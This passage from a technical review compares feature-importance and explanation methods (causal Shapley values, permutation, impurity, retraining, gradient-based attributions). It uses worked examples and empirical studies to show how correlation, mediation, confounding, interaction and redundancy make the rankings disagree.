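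Statisticians call a feature like carbohydrates a suppressor. It carries no information about the outcome by itself, but it improves the prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. In the causal graph, arrows run from both carbohydrates and diabetes to glucose, which makes glucose a collider. Independent causes of a collider become correlated among cases with the same value of the collider. The negative credit for carbohydrates comes entirely from this correlation.

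In Martin and Haufe's correction, the analyst observes the feature under study but intervenes on the features already known, which they call its context. If the analyst set someone's glucose to 140, the reading would no longer depend on whether that person had diabetes. Learning the reading, or the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast, would then not change the probability of diabetes, so carbohydrates get a value of zero. Glucose keeps its value of 0.17 because setting the carbohydrates has the same effect on this calculation as observing them.

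The corrected values total 0.17, so they no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, which is 2% − 15%, or −0.13. They are also unsuitable for explaining a classifier, because a good classifier for this task would use carbohydrates, and the −0.30 correctly describes how much the meal lowered its prediction. It would be a mistake to read this number as a fact about diabetes. Causal Shapley values do not prevent this mistake, since they also explain the model's output, and Martin and Haufe find that they too give carbohydrates a spurious negative value.

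Scoring every feature on its own would also give carbohydrates zero, but it would miss features that are informative only in combination, which Martin and Haufe's method can still detect. They tested it on a second artificial example, in which a model predicts diabetes from glucose, long-term blood sugar and body mass index. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, and the correction reversed this. In real data on eight proteins with a known causal graph, the correction removed similar anomalies for two of the proteins. But the real data have no correct importance values to compare against, so this result shows only that the method behaves as intended.

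The calculation also takes a lot of computing time, because it requires two fitted models for every combination of a feature and a context, and the number of contexts doubles with each added feature.

### What an analyst has to know

Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that analysts rarely have a complete causal graph, and their method accepts a partial causal order of the features. For the bike rentals, they assumed the date comes first, then the season, then the weather. Within each group of features, the analyst only has to decide whether the features are correlated because of a confounder or because they influence each other.

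A hidden confounder can invalidate the results even if every arrow between the recorded features seems plausible. Suppose an unmeasured common cause links X₁ and X₂ in the two-feature case. An analyst who assumes that X₁ causes X₂ will give x₁ an attribution of 0.4, although setting X₁ would change nothing.

The feature also has to be something a person could in principle change. A clinic can't set a patient's age. It can try to lower a patient's weight, but diet, medication and surgery may have different effects on blood pressure and glucose, so "the effect of weight" is ambiguous until someone says how the weight changes. This problem doesn't arise for an intervention on the input, because it is always possible to type a different age into the classifier.

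Experiments are the most reliable source of causal knowledge. If a company decides at random who receives an e-mail, no confounder can link the e-mail to later purchases. Without an experiment, an analyst can try to infer the graph from correlations in the data, but often several graphs fit equally well. In the two-feature case, the three causal explanations produce the same distribution, so even unlimited data could not distinguish them.

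The same problem affects the six-column example. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring graphs, starts by linking every pair of features and removes a link if the two features are independent given some of the others. It would correctly remove the links among the B columns, since they are independent given A, and keep the three links to A. But it could not determine the directions of those links. The true graph, in which A causes all three B columns, fits the data no better than a graph in which B1 causes A and A causes B2 and B3, or the corresponding graphs with B2 or B3 as the root.

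These graphs lead to different rankings. In the true graph, raising A by one standard deviation raises the score by 3, which puts A first. If B1 were the root, raising A would add only 2, because B1 would not change. Raising B1 would add 2.83 and put B1 first, because A, B2 and B3 would all rise with it. Averaging over the four possible graphs gives 2.5 for D, 2.25 for A and 1.77 for each B, an order that is wrong for every one of the graphs.

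### Inferring the graph and then explaining

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the PC algorithm to choose the graph. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow by regression and averages over the graphs that PC can't distinguish. The method then calculates causal Shapley values, multiplies each by the feature's share of the total causal effect on the outcome, and rescales the results so they add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

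Multiplying each feature's contribution by its causal share exaggerates the gaps between features. Suppose a model adds two independent features whose correct contributions to a prediction are 3 and 1. If their causal shares are 75% and 25%, the products are 2.25 and 0.25, and rescaling them to a total of 4 gives 3.6 and 0.4. The ratio between the contributions has grown from three to one to nine to one, even though the graph and the effects were correct.

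The method also conflates a feature's effect on the model's output with its effect on the outcome. In one test with artificial data, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also led people to drink more coffee, but coffee had no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a value of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. Zero is correct for coffee's effect on cancer, but wrong for its effect on the model's output if the fitted model relied on coffee as a proxy for smoking.

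Ng and colleagues also used medical data on irritable bowel syndrome (31 features) and colorectal cancer (21 features). They gave a random forest the features one at a time, starting with those each method ranked most important, and measured how well it separated patients with and without the disease. Perfect separation scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP and a conditional method both scored 0.859, and Kernel SHAP scored 0.855. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.627 and Kernel SHAP scored 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs. The test also favours methods that rank predictive features highly, whether or not those features cause the disease, so even a clear win would be weak evidence that a method had identified causes.

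Causal SHAP assumes no hidden confounders. Ng and colleagues plan to relax this assumption and account for uncertainty about the graph.

### Predicting the effects directly

In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) estimate causal effects without being given a causal graph. They trained a neural network on millions of artificial cases, in tables generated from random causal models whose true effects they could calculate. Given a new table, the network estimates how much the outcome would change if someone moved each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above. The network doesn't need a classifier, so its ranking of the features describes only their effects on the outcome.

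The team compared FADO with other methods on 500 new artificial tables for each kind of data. The table below shows the correlation between the estimated and true effects for artificial tables with five features. LiNGAM, PC, GES and FCI infer a causal graph, from which the team calculated the effects.

| Method | Linear, Gaussian | Linear, non-Gaussian | Hidden confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
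| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| PC | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| GES | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| FCI | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Permutation importance | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Plain correlation with the outcome | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

These results support the common objection that, in causal attribution, a wrong graph produces a wrong ranking that looks as authoritative as a correct one. LiNGAM was almost perfect on linear data with non-Gaussian noise, where the shape of the noise reveals the direction of each arrow. Gaussian noise doesn't reveal the direction, and there LiNGAM still returned a graph, but its correlation with the true effects fell to 0.39. Effects calculated from PC, GES and FCI graphs matched the true effects less closely than plain correlation did, although correlation is not a causal measure.

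FADO did better than the graph methods in most of these tests, but the artificial tables came from the same families of causal models as its training data. When several causal models fit a table equally well, FADO can only average their effects, weighted by how common each model was in training. So its estimates for Gaussian data partly depend on which training examples its designers chose.

FADO showed other weaknesses in tests with real data. Flaxman and colleagues took real patient features, simulated outcomes from them, and added decoy columns that had no effect on the outcome. FADO assigned almost no effect to columns of random noise. But it assigned proxies an average effect of between 0.18 and 0.53 standard deviations of the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it reliably sets proxies to zero. The researchers also added a noisy copy of the outcome to data from a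 randomized marketing experiment. FADO gave this copy an effect of 1.03 and the real treatment an effect of about −0.01, even though the treatment was the only column the experiment had shown to matter.

FADO did better on 124 randomized trials without decoys. Its estimates of the treatment effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, compared with 0.96 for CausalPFN, a network designed for this task. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features, not for estimating the size of an effect. They also repeated its estimates on random resamples of each table and found that the features whose estimates varied most tended to have the largest errors. An analyst can use this variation to decide which parts of a ranking to distrust, but the confidence intervals computed from it are not accurate enough to rely on.

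## When do the rankings agree, and what makes them diverge?

Permutation, tree and causal rankings tend to agree when the features are independent and the score adds up their separate effects. For a variance ranking to agree with them, every feature must also have the same weight. Correlation, mediation, confounding, interaction and redundancy each cause a different set of methods to disagree.

### The six-column example under every method

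This table shows the results for the six-column classifier. The rows use different units (variances, shares of changed predictions, decreases in impurity, changes in the score), so only the order within a row matters.

| Ranking | N | A | Each B | D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 | N |
| Plain shuffle | 0 | 0 | 0.155 | 0.272 | D |
| Conditional shuffle | 0 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.272 | D |
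| Removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.199 | D |
| First tree split | 0 | 0.123 | 0.106 | 0.079 | A |
| Input raised | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.5 | D |
| Real quantity raised | 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 2.5 | A |

Three features each come first in at least one ranking, and the classifier doesn't use two of them. No method ranks any individual B column first, although shuffling all three B columns together changes more predictions than shuffling D.

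A ranks first both in the tree and under real interventions, but for different reasons. The tree splits on A because A is correlated with the score, regardless of which way the causal arrows point. The ranking by real interventions depends on the direction of those arrows.

### Making the columns independent

Now suppose B1, B2 and B3 no longer contain A. Each is an independent Gaussian column that still has a variance of 2, and the classifier's formula stays the same. The variance of the score falls from 18.25 to 12.25, because the B columns no longer rise and fall together.

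| Ranking | N | A | Each B | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Plain or conditional shuffle | 0 | 0 | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Removal and retraining | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.253 |
| First tree split | 0 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.128 |
| Input or real quantity raised | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.5 |

Every method except variance now ranks D first, the B columns next, and A and N last. The plain and conditional shuffles give identical results because the other columns contain no information about the one being shuffled. Raising an input has the same effect as raising the real quantity because no feature affects another.

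The agreement is not a coincidence of these numbers. Let s be the share of the score's variance that comes from one feature, which is its squared weight times its variance, divided by 12.25. This is 0.51 for D and 0.16 for each B. For independent Gaussian features and a weighted sum,

predictions changed by a shuffle = arccos(1 − s)/π

predictions changed by retraining = arcsin(√s)/π

decrease in impurity at the first split = 2 × (arcsin(√s)/π)²

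Raising a feature by one standard deviation changes the score by √s times 3.5, the score's standard deviation. All four quantities increase with s, so ranking the features by any of them gives the same order.

The shuffle and the first split rank the features identically, but their relative scores differ. D scores 1.8 times as high as each B under the shuffle and 3.7 times as high at the first split.

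The variance ranking still differs because it leaves out the weights. If all six columns had the same weight in the same units, the variance ranking would be correct, and N would lead every ranking because it would account for most of the score.

### Sums of curved effects

The agreement also holds for some formulas that aren't weighted sums. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) studies additive models, where the response is the sum of a separate, possibly curved, effect for each feature, plus noise. If the features are independent, each feature's impurity importance approaches the variance of its effect as the data grows. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) gives a matching result for permutation importance, which approaches twice that variance. The two methods therefore rank the features identically.

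Scornet's proof covers only trees that predict a number and that stop splitting while their leaves still contain many cases. Scornet warns that extending it to classification is not straightforward. The six-column example shows the difficulty. Its score is a sum of separate effects, but its class is not, because a change in D changes the class only if it moves the score across the threshold, which depends on the B columns. The calculation above therefore shows that the rankings agree for the first split, but not that they agree for a full classification tree.

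Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, compare three measures of how much a feature helps predict a number: how much it helps on its own, how much it adds when all the other features are already available, and its Shapley value. They note that the three coincide only in very special cases, such as additive models with independent features. Real tabular data rarely meets these conditions.

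### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Rankings in different units are hard to compare, but most of these methods have a zero that means no importance. Raskutti and colleagues use this zero to sort the methods, defining five notions of an irrelevant feature. The table below applies these notions to the six-column example, with the classifier's output as the response.

| Notion | A feature is irrelevant if | Irrelevant columns |
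|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing its value never changes the model's output | N, A |
| Marginal | knowing it alone gives no information about the response | N |
| Conditional | knowing it adds no information once all the others are known | N, A |
| Risk-based | the best model of a chosen type predicts equally well without it | N, A |
| Causal | setting it in the world doesn't change the distribution of the response | N |

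N has the largest variance but is irrelevant in all five senses, so variance doesn't measure relevance in any of them. A is relevant to someone who wants to change the score but not to someone studying the formula.

Plain permutation tests for functional relevance, conditional permutation for conditional relevance, and leave-one-out retraining for risk-based relevance. Impurity importance doesn't clearly match any one type, because a tree's first split depends on marginal relevance, but its later splits depend on the earlier ones and on how the algorithm breaks ties. *Feature Importance* (2023) uses three broader categories: importance for the process that generated the data, importance in a given fitted model, and causal importance.

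The choice of notion can have legal and moral consequences. Raskutti and colleagues show that several definitions of fairness require a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, to be irrelevant in different senses. Demographic parity uses the marginal notion and requires predictions to be independent of ethnicity. Counterfactual fairness uses the causal notion and requires predictions to stay the same if we intervene on ethnicity. A model that uses zip code but not ethnicity passes the functional test but can fail demographic parity.

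Raskutti and colleagues also prove that some pairs of notions coincide under certain conditions. These results concern only whether a feature is irrelevant. Two methods can agree about every irrelevant feature and still rank the relevant ones differently, as the plain and conditional shuffles do with D and the three B columns taken as a group.

### Redundant features

Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if the features determine the response exactly, the formula has no sudden jumps, and no feature can be worked out from the others. The proof also needs some technical conditions on the distribution. Column A has no effect on the output of the six-column formula, so it also adds no information about the response once the B columns and D are known.

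Duplicate columns break this link. Suppose x₂ is an exact copy of x₁ and the model computes ½x₁ + ½x₂. Each column is irrelevant given the other, so conditional permutation and retraining give both an importance of zero. But the model uses both columns. Raising x₁ from 0 to 2 while x₂ stays at 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, although no real case has x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0. If the columns have a variance of 1, plain permutation gives each an importance of 0.5.

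Near copies have almost the same effect as exact copies. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use pairs of features that enter the formula only through their average. If each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the pair contributes 0.95 to the variance of a linear response. Three correct measures of one member's contribution then give different values. It accounts for 0.90 by itself, adds only 0.05 when its partner is already available, and has a Shapley value of 0.475, half of the total.

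### Interactions

If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. That is, if it adds no information to the full set, it is also uninformative on its own.

The rankings diverge for the exclusive-or of two coin flips, because neither coin is informative without the other. A ranking based on single features gives both coins zero, while permutation importance, computed on the exact formula, ranks both highly.

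Raskutti and colleagues give another example intended to show a feature that is marginally but not conditionally irrelevant, but the example is wrong. They flip a coin X₁, create X₂ by reversing X₁ whenever a second fair coin lands heads, and set the response equal to X₁. They claim that X₂ is informative once X₁ is known, but X₁ already determines the response, so X₂ is irrelevant both marginally and conditionally. The example would work if the response were equal to the second coin, which is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂.

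Interaction and correlation can also occur together. In an example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, the response is the product of two independent standard Gaussian features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, is a proxy for Z that doesn't enter the formula. With a correlation of 0.9 between Q and Z, the methods give these scores:

| Measure | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive value alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
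| Plain shuffle of the exact formula | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Value beyond the other features | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

Z and W play the same role in the formula, and the plain shuffle treats them equally. W adds far more value beyond the other features than Z does, because only Z has a substitute, Q. The Shapley calculation gives Q some credit because Q helps predict the response when W is known and Z is not. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen argue that this credit is not an error, since Shapley values are meant to share predictive information among the features that carry it.

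As with exclusive-or, a single tree can divide the credit for a product of two features unequally. In Scornet's example, both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the response is four times their product. The first split lowers the response's variance by 0.25, and splitting both resulting groups on the other feature lowers it by another 0.31. The feature used second gets more credit, so Scornet considers averaging over many trees essential when features interact.

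### A model class that is too simple

Risk-based and conditional irrelevance coincide if the model class can represent the true relationship both with and without the feature, and if the error measure rewards predicting the whole distribution of the response correctly.

A linear model can fail the flexibility condition. Suppose x₁ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x₂ = x₁², and the response equals x₂. Then x₂ is conditionally irrelevant, because it can be computed from x₁. But a linear model can't square its inputs. It predicts perfectly with x₂, but without x₂ the best it can do is predict the average, so its squared error rises from 0 to 0.089, the full variance of the response. Retraining therefore gives x₂ all the importance if the model is linear, but none if the model is flexible enough to learn the square of x₁.

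Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measured a similar effect in simulations with 200 or 1,000 cases and 10 or 50 features. They checked how many of the true formula's features reached the top of a leave-one-out ranking. When the formula was a sum of products, boosted trees and two pretrained models for tables recovered about 80% of these features on average, while an elastic net, a linear model, recovered 37%. The elastic net was competitive with the others on linear formulas, so the ranking method didn't cause its low recovery on products.

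The measure of error can also hide a feature's importance. Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average response, so a feature that makes house prices more variable without changing their average doesn't help reduce it. Retraining under squared error gives such a feature an importance of zero, even though it would matter to a bank that wants to know the risk of a large loss.

### Randomized features

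If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, which rules out confounders, the feature is marginally irrelevant exactly when it is causally irrelevant.

Without randomization, a confounder can make a feature relevant in the marginal sense but not in the causal sense. A barometer predicts storms because air pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, but moving its needle by hand doesn't prevent a storm. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for feature importance, notes that zero importance can amount to conditional independence under suitable measures of error, but that positive importance does not imply a causal effect.

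A mediator causes the opposite disagreement, and randomization does not prevent it. Raskutti and colleagues use a chain in which X determines M and M determines the response. Setting X changes the response, but X adds no information once M is known, so X is causally relevant but conditionally irrelevant. Their example mixes mediation with duplication because M is an exact copy of X. Column A is a cleaner example because the B columns add their own noise, so they are not exact copies of A. Raising A raises the score by 3, yet conditional permutation gives A an importance of zero.

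### Ten simulated mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues tested these distinctions on ten artificial mechanisms, each with 18 features, of which six had a designed role and twelve were noise. For each mechanism they generated seven datasets with 50 cases, seven with 500 and seven with 5,000. They calculated the share of each method's total importance that fell on irrelevant features, under each notion of irrelevance.

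Plain permutation did well on quadratic effects and interactions, including exclusive-or. It also credited both members of redundant pairs, which agrees with the functional notion because both enter the formula.

Leave-one-out retraining detected the quadratic effects but not the interactions. On redundant pairs, it gave every designed feature little importance because removing one member of a pair barely lowers accuracy. Random errors gave the noise columns scores of similar size, so the scores did not clearly separate the designed features from noise.

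**Impurity importance** behaved much like retraining, except that it gave high importance to both members of redundant pairs.

SAGE, a version of Shapley values that divides the reduction in prediction error among the features, had the largest share of misplaced credit on mediated chains. If x₁ affects x₂, x₂ affects x₃, and only x₃ enters the formula for the response, then x₁ and x₂ add nothing once x₃ is known. But SAGE averages over the orders in which features can be revealed, and x₁ and x₂ get credit from the orders where they come before x₃. This credit is a mistake under the functional, conditional and risk-based notions of importance, but correct under the causal notion, because x₁ and x₂ do affect the response.

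The trends were the same with 5,000 cases as with 500, so larger samples would not have removed the disagreements. The comparison between permutation and retraining is not entirely fair, because permutation used the exact formula that generated the data, while retraining had to learn the interactions from a sample. Some of the gap between them comes from this advantage rather than from a difference in what they measure.

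One of the paper's labels is also questionable. In the mechanism with redundant pairs, the second member of each pair is a slightly noisy copy of the first, and the response contains three times the average of the two. Raising the copy by 1 therefore raises the response by 1.5, which makes the copy causally relevant, but Raskutti and colleagues label it causally irrelevant. Crediting it under permutation is correct by the causal notion. The conditional and risk-based labels are only approximately correct, because the copy's small noise also enters the response. For the same design, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen count both members as active and give each a small positive conditional importance.

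### Splitting the data until methods agree

If correlation and interaction cause the disagreements, the methods should agree on subsets of the data in which both are weak. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, look for such subsets. One of their examples is the formula

3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

in which x₂ and x₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₄ tends to be higher when x₃ is 1. Averaged over all cases, x₁ has no effect alone, because its effect is 3x₁ when x₂ is 1 and −3x₁ when x₂ is −1. With x₂ known, its effect is large. Splitting the data by x₂ removes this conflict, since within each half x₁ has the same effect under both measures. Splitting by x₃ does the same for the correlation between x₃ and x₄, which otherwise separates marginal from conditional explanations.

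Herbinger and colleagues applied the idea to hourly bike rentals, using three kinds of model and a small decision tree to choose the subsets. With at most eight subsets, the gap between plain and conditional permutation importance shrank to 2–5% of its original size. The gap between permutation importance, which includes interactions, and a measure that leaves them out shrank to 3–6% of its original size.

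The algorithm chose the subsets to shrink these gaps, so some reduction was certain. But the team measured the gaps on cases not used to choose the subsets, and it is informative that so few subsets were enough, because effects that change gradually would require many more. Herbinger and colleagues prove that, within the family of methods they consider, differences come only from how a method fills in missing features and how it treats interactions. That family excludes variance, impurity importance and interventions in the world, so the proof doesn't cover every disagreement in the six-column table.

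### Twelve rankings of tumor data

Raskutti and colleagues also compared methods on 461 breast tumors, 362 ductal and 99 lobular. A random forest predicted each tumor's type from 300 measurements of gene activity, microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) and proteins. In cross-validation, given a random tumor of each type, it ranked the two correctly 77% of the time. The researchers applied twelve importance methods, rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1, and analyzed the results with PCA, treating each method as a row. They left out one method, which had given every feature a score of zero.

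The first component explained 80.1% of the variance between methods. It separated methods that spread importance over many features, such as correlation and retraining, from those that concentrated it on a few. Raskutti and colleagues suggest that the scores are spread out because most features carry some predictive information. Noise could also explain the spread, since the retraining scores came from a test set of about 138 tumors, and taking absolute values turns random negative scores into positive importance. Either way, we can learn little about rankings from such a component, because two methods can put features in the same order even when one concentrates its scores much more than the other.

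The second component explained 13.8% of the variance and did concern which features ranked highest. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's gradients between a baseline and the actual case, gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin, and the predicted probability changed steeply with its level. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial stand-in to test for conditional relevance, did not detect it. By contrast, knockoffs and the lasso both ranked one microRNA highly, although the forest's average prediction hardly changed with its level.

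The disagreement fits the difference between functional and conditional relevance, but the methods also used different models. Integrated gradients described the forest, the lasso fitted a linear model, and retraining used boosted trees. Nobody knows the correct ranking for these tumors, so we can't tell from the data how much of the disagreement came from the notions of relevance and how much from the models.

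### Which cause separates which methods

Several causes can affect one feature at once. Feature A, for example, leads two rankings and scores zero in four others because it differs from the other columns through both correlation and mediation.

| Cause | Example | Methods it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | D has a variance of 0.01 and a weight of 25 | Variance, gradients and fixed-size nudges from shuffling, trees and retraining |
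| Correlation | Each B changes 15.5% of predictions under a plain shuffle and 10.6% under a conditional one | Plain permutation and marginal Shapley values from conditional permutation, retraining and conditional Shapley values |
| Mediation | A affects the score only through the B columns | Interventions in the world from interventions on the input, permutation and retraining |
| Confounding | A barometer predicts storms without causing them | Trees, retraining and other predictive measures from interventions in the world |
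| Interaction | Exclusive-or | Measures of one feature alone, including a tree's first split, from permutation, retraining and Shapley values |
| Redundancy | Two identical columns that enter the formula equally | Conditional permutation and retraining, which give both zero, from plain permutation, trees and Shapley values |

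## How often do the rankings disagree in practice?

Feature rankings on real data often disagree, but how often depends on the measure of disagreement. Two methods that explain the same prediction tend to share several top features but order them differently. A single method can also give different rankings for two equally accurate models, or for two training runs of one algorithm.

### Measuring disagreement

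Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their job. Of these, 22 almost always use several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they often see the methods disagree. To judge disagreement, the data scientists looked mainly at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the raw importance values of different methods can't be compared.

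Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. For example, suppose two methods explain why a bank's model refused a loan. A positive value means the feature pushed toward refusal.

| Feature | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | +0.40 | −0.35 |
| Income | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Debt | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| Savings | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| Age | +0.05 | +0.02 |

Four of the measures compare the top k features, those with the largest absolute values. The other two compare the order of all the features, or of a few the analyst cares about. The next table uses k = 3. Its last column gives the average result for two explanations with random orders and random signs.

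| Measure | What it counts | Loan example | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k that both methods name | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Rank agreement | Same, but the feature must also have the same rank | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Sign agreement | Same as the first, but the sign must also match | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Signed rank agreement | Rank and sign must both match | 0 | 0.10 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders | 0.70 | 0 |
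| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The same two explanations score 0.8 on one measure and 0 on another. Any two sets of three features out of five must overlap, so random rankings would average a feature agreement of 0.60, and a score of 0.67 is only slightly above that.

### Six methods on the same prediction

In a study published in its final version in 2024, Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to four datasets. One covers 4,937 criminal defendants, each described by seven features, whom the commercial COMPAS system rated as low or high risk of reoffending. Another covers 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features each. The other two contain news articles and photographs. The team trained four kinds of classifier on the defendant and loan data, and used one neural network for the text and another for the images.

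All six methods explain single predictions. Kernel SHAP approximates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around the case. The other four start from gradients:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the case
- gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value
- integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the case

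On the COMPAS network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants, meaning that the two methods' feature orders were closer to reversed than to identical. Rank agreement fell as k grew, so the methods agreed more about the first feature than about later ones. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on the loan data, which has more features to rank. Compared with logistic regression, neural networks showed similar or stronger disagreement.

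The feature agreement scores for COMPAS are hard to interpret because Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Two such lists always share at least three features, and random lists score 0.71 on average. The team treats any score below 0.75 as a real disagreement, so random rankings would almost count as agreeing. Rank agreement is more informative here, since random rankings would average only 0.14.

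The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad on every model, as did gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The six-column example shows why, using a case with B1 = 2, B2 = −1, B3 = 0.5 and D = 0.01. The plain gradient is 25 for D and 1 for each B, so D ranks first. Gradient times input is 2 for B1, −1 for B2, 0.5 for B3 and 0.25 for D, so D ranks last of the four features that the classifier uses. In a weighted sum, SmoothGrad equals the plain gradient, and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero equal gradient times input. The plain gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a feature, while gradient times input measures how much the feature's current value contributes. Much of the measured disagreement between the two pairs therefore comes from their different definitions, and more computation would not remove it.

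The results for text and images varied even more. For the news articles, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. That is poor, though random orders of about 44 words would score only 0.02. For the photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked whole segments of the image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, with a correlation of 0.001. Larger parts may make agreement easier, but the two pairs also use different methods, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the size of the parts.

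### How data scientists settle conflicts

Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, 12 of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews. In 68% of responses, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked pairs with high disagreement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods conflict, but it does suggest that the measures match what people notice.

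Participants who saw a conflict could choose one explanation or answer "it depends". They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the conflicts that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method has a better theory or a more recent paper (33%).
- One explanation fits the participant's intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%).

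The first and third reasons would lead to the same choice whatever the two explanations contained. Choosing by intuition has a different drawback. People often explain a model to find out whether it relies on something it shouldn't, and an analyst who prefers the expected answer is likely to discard the explanation that would have revealed the problem.

The researchers then asked about everyday work, and 14 of the 19 people who answered had run into disagreements. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favorite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no clear way to decide, and one of them hoped that researchers would "provide some guidance". Only two proposed to measure which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's main figure, that 86% of respondents use ad hoc rules or are unsure, is therefore based on 12 of 14 people. They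 all work with explanation methods and were recruited largely through specialist groups, so the figure is weak evidence about data scientists in general.

Measuring faithfulness would not necessarily resolve the disagreement either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) compares several faithfulness metrics on tabular classification problems and finds that they also disagree.

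### Rankings of whole models

Averaging importance over many cases removes only some of the disagreement. *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) compared rankings for models that predict severe weather and freezing road surfaces. On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features but gave only two or three features the same rank. If the six shared features had been in random positions, fewer than one would have matched on average. The methods therefore agreed fairly well on which features belong near the top, but less well on their order.

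In *The Impact of Feature Importance Methods on the Interpretation of Defect Classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2021) used data from 18 software projects to study six kinds of classifier that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. Permutation importance and SHAP, which work with any classifier, agreed strongly on the top feature and the top three. Built-in methods specific to one kind of classifier, such as a forest's impurity importance, gave very different rankings. Interactions between features affected the built-in methods but not the other two, and removing features that interacted brought the rankings closer together. This fits the simulations with known formulas, where interactions also made the methods disagree.

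Permutation importance and SHAP can share the same errors because both usually fill in features with values from the whole dataset, ignoring correlations between features. Their strong agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

### Equally good models under one method

We can also keep the explanation method fixed and compare different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four kinds of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, three times each. It then compared the models' Shapley values for test cases that all five models put in the same class. This produced 93,510 comparisons, each between two models' explanations of one case.

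The average rank correlation was 0.57, and in 35.4% of comparisons it was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models but only 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. In a separate analysis of the top three features, reported for 20 datasets, at least one of the three differed in 76.8% of pairs.

That figure includes even slight disagreements, such as when two models share the first two features but swap the third and fourth. Only 8.0% of pairs had none of their top three features in common. With 20 features, two random lists of three would have nothing in common about 60% of the time, so the models' lists overlapped far more than chance would predict.

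Still, some of the differences would matter to the people concerned. On census income data, the main reasons given for the tree model's predictions were usually marital status, relationship and occupation. For the logistic regression, they were education, sex and age, even though the people and the predicted class were the same. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag the logistic regression but not the tree model.

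Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can learn and linear models can't. If income depends on education multiplied by experience, the credit for education changes with experience in a tree model but not in a linear one. More data would improve both models without removing this difference. The paper also offers a proof that the gap persists if the true formula contains an interaction.

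The size of the gap is less certain, partly because the models agreed on the class but not necessarily on the score. One might have given an extreme score to a case that the other scored near the decision threshold. The logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate on average than the tree models. In addition, the study used different software for the two kinds of model, with an exact algorithm for trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, which is plausible, but part of the original gap may have come from the difference in software.

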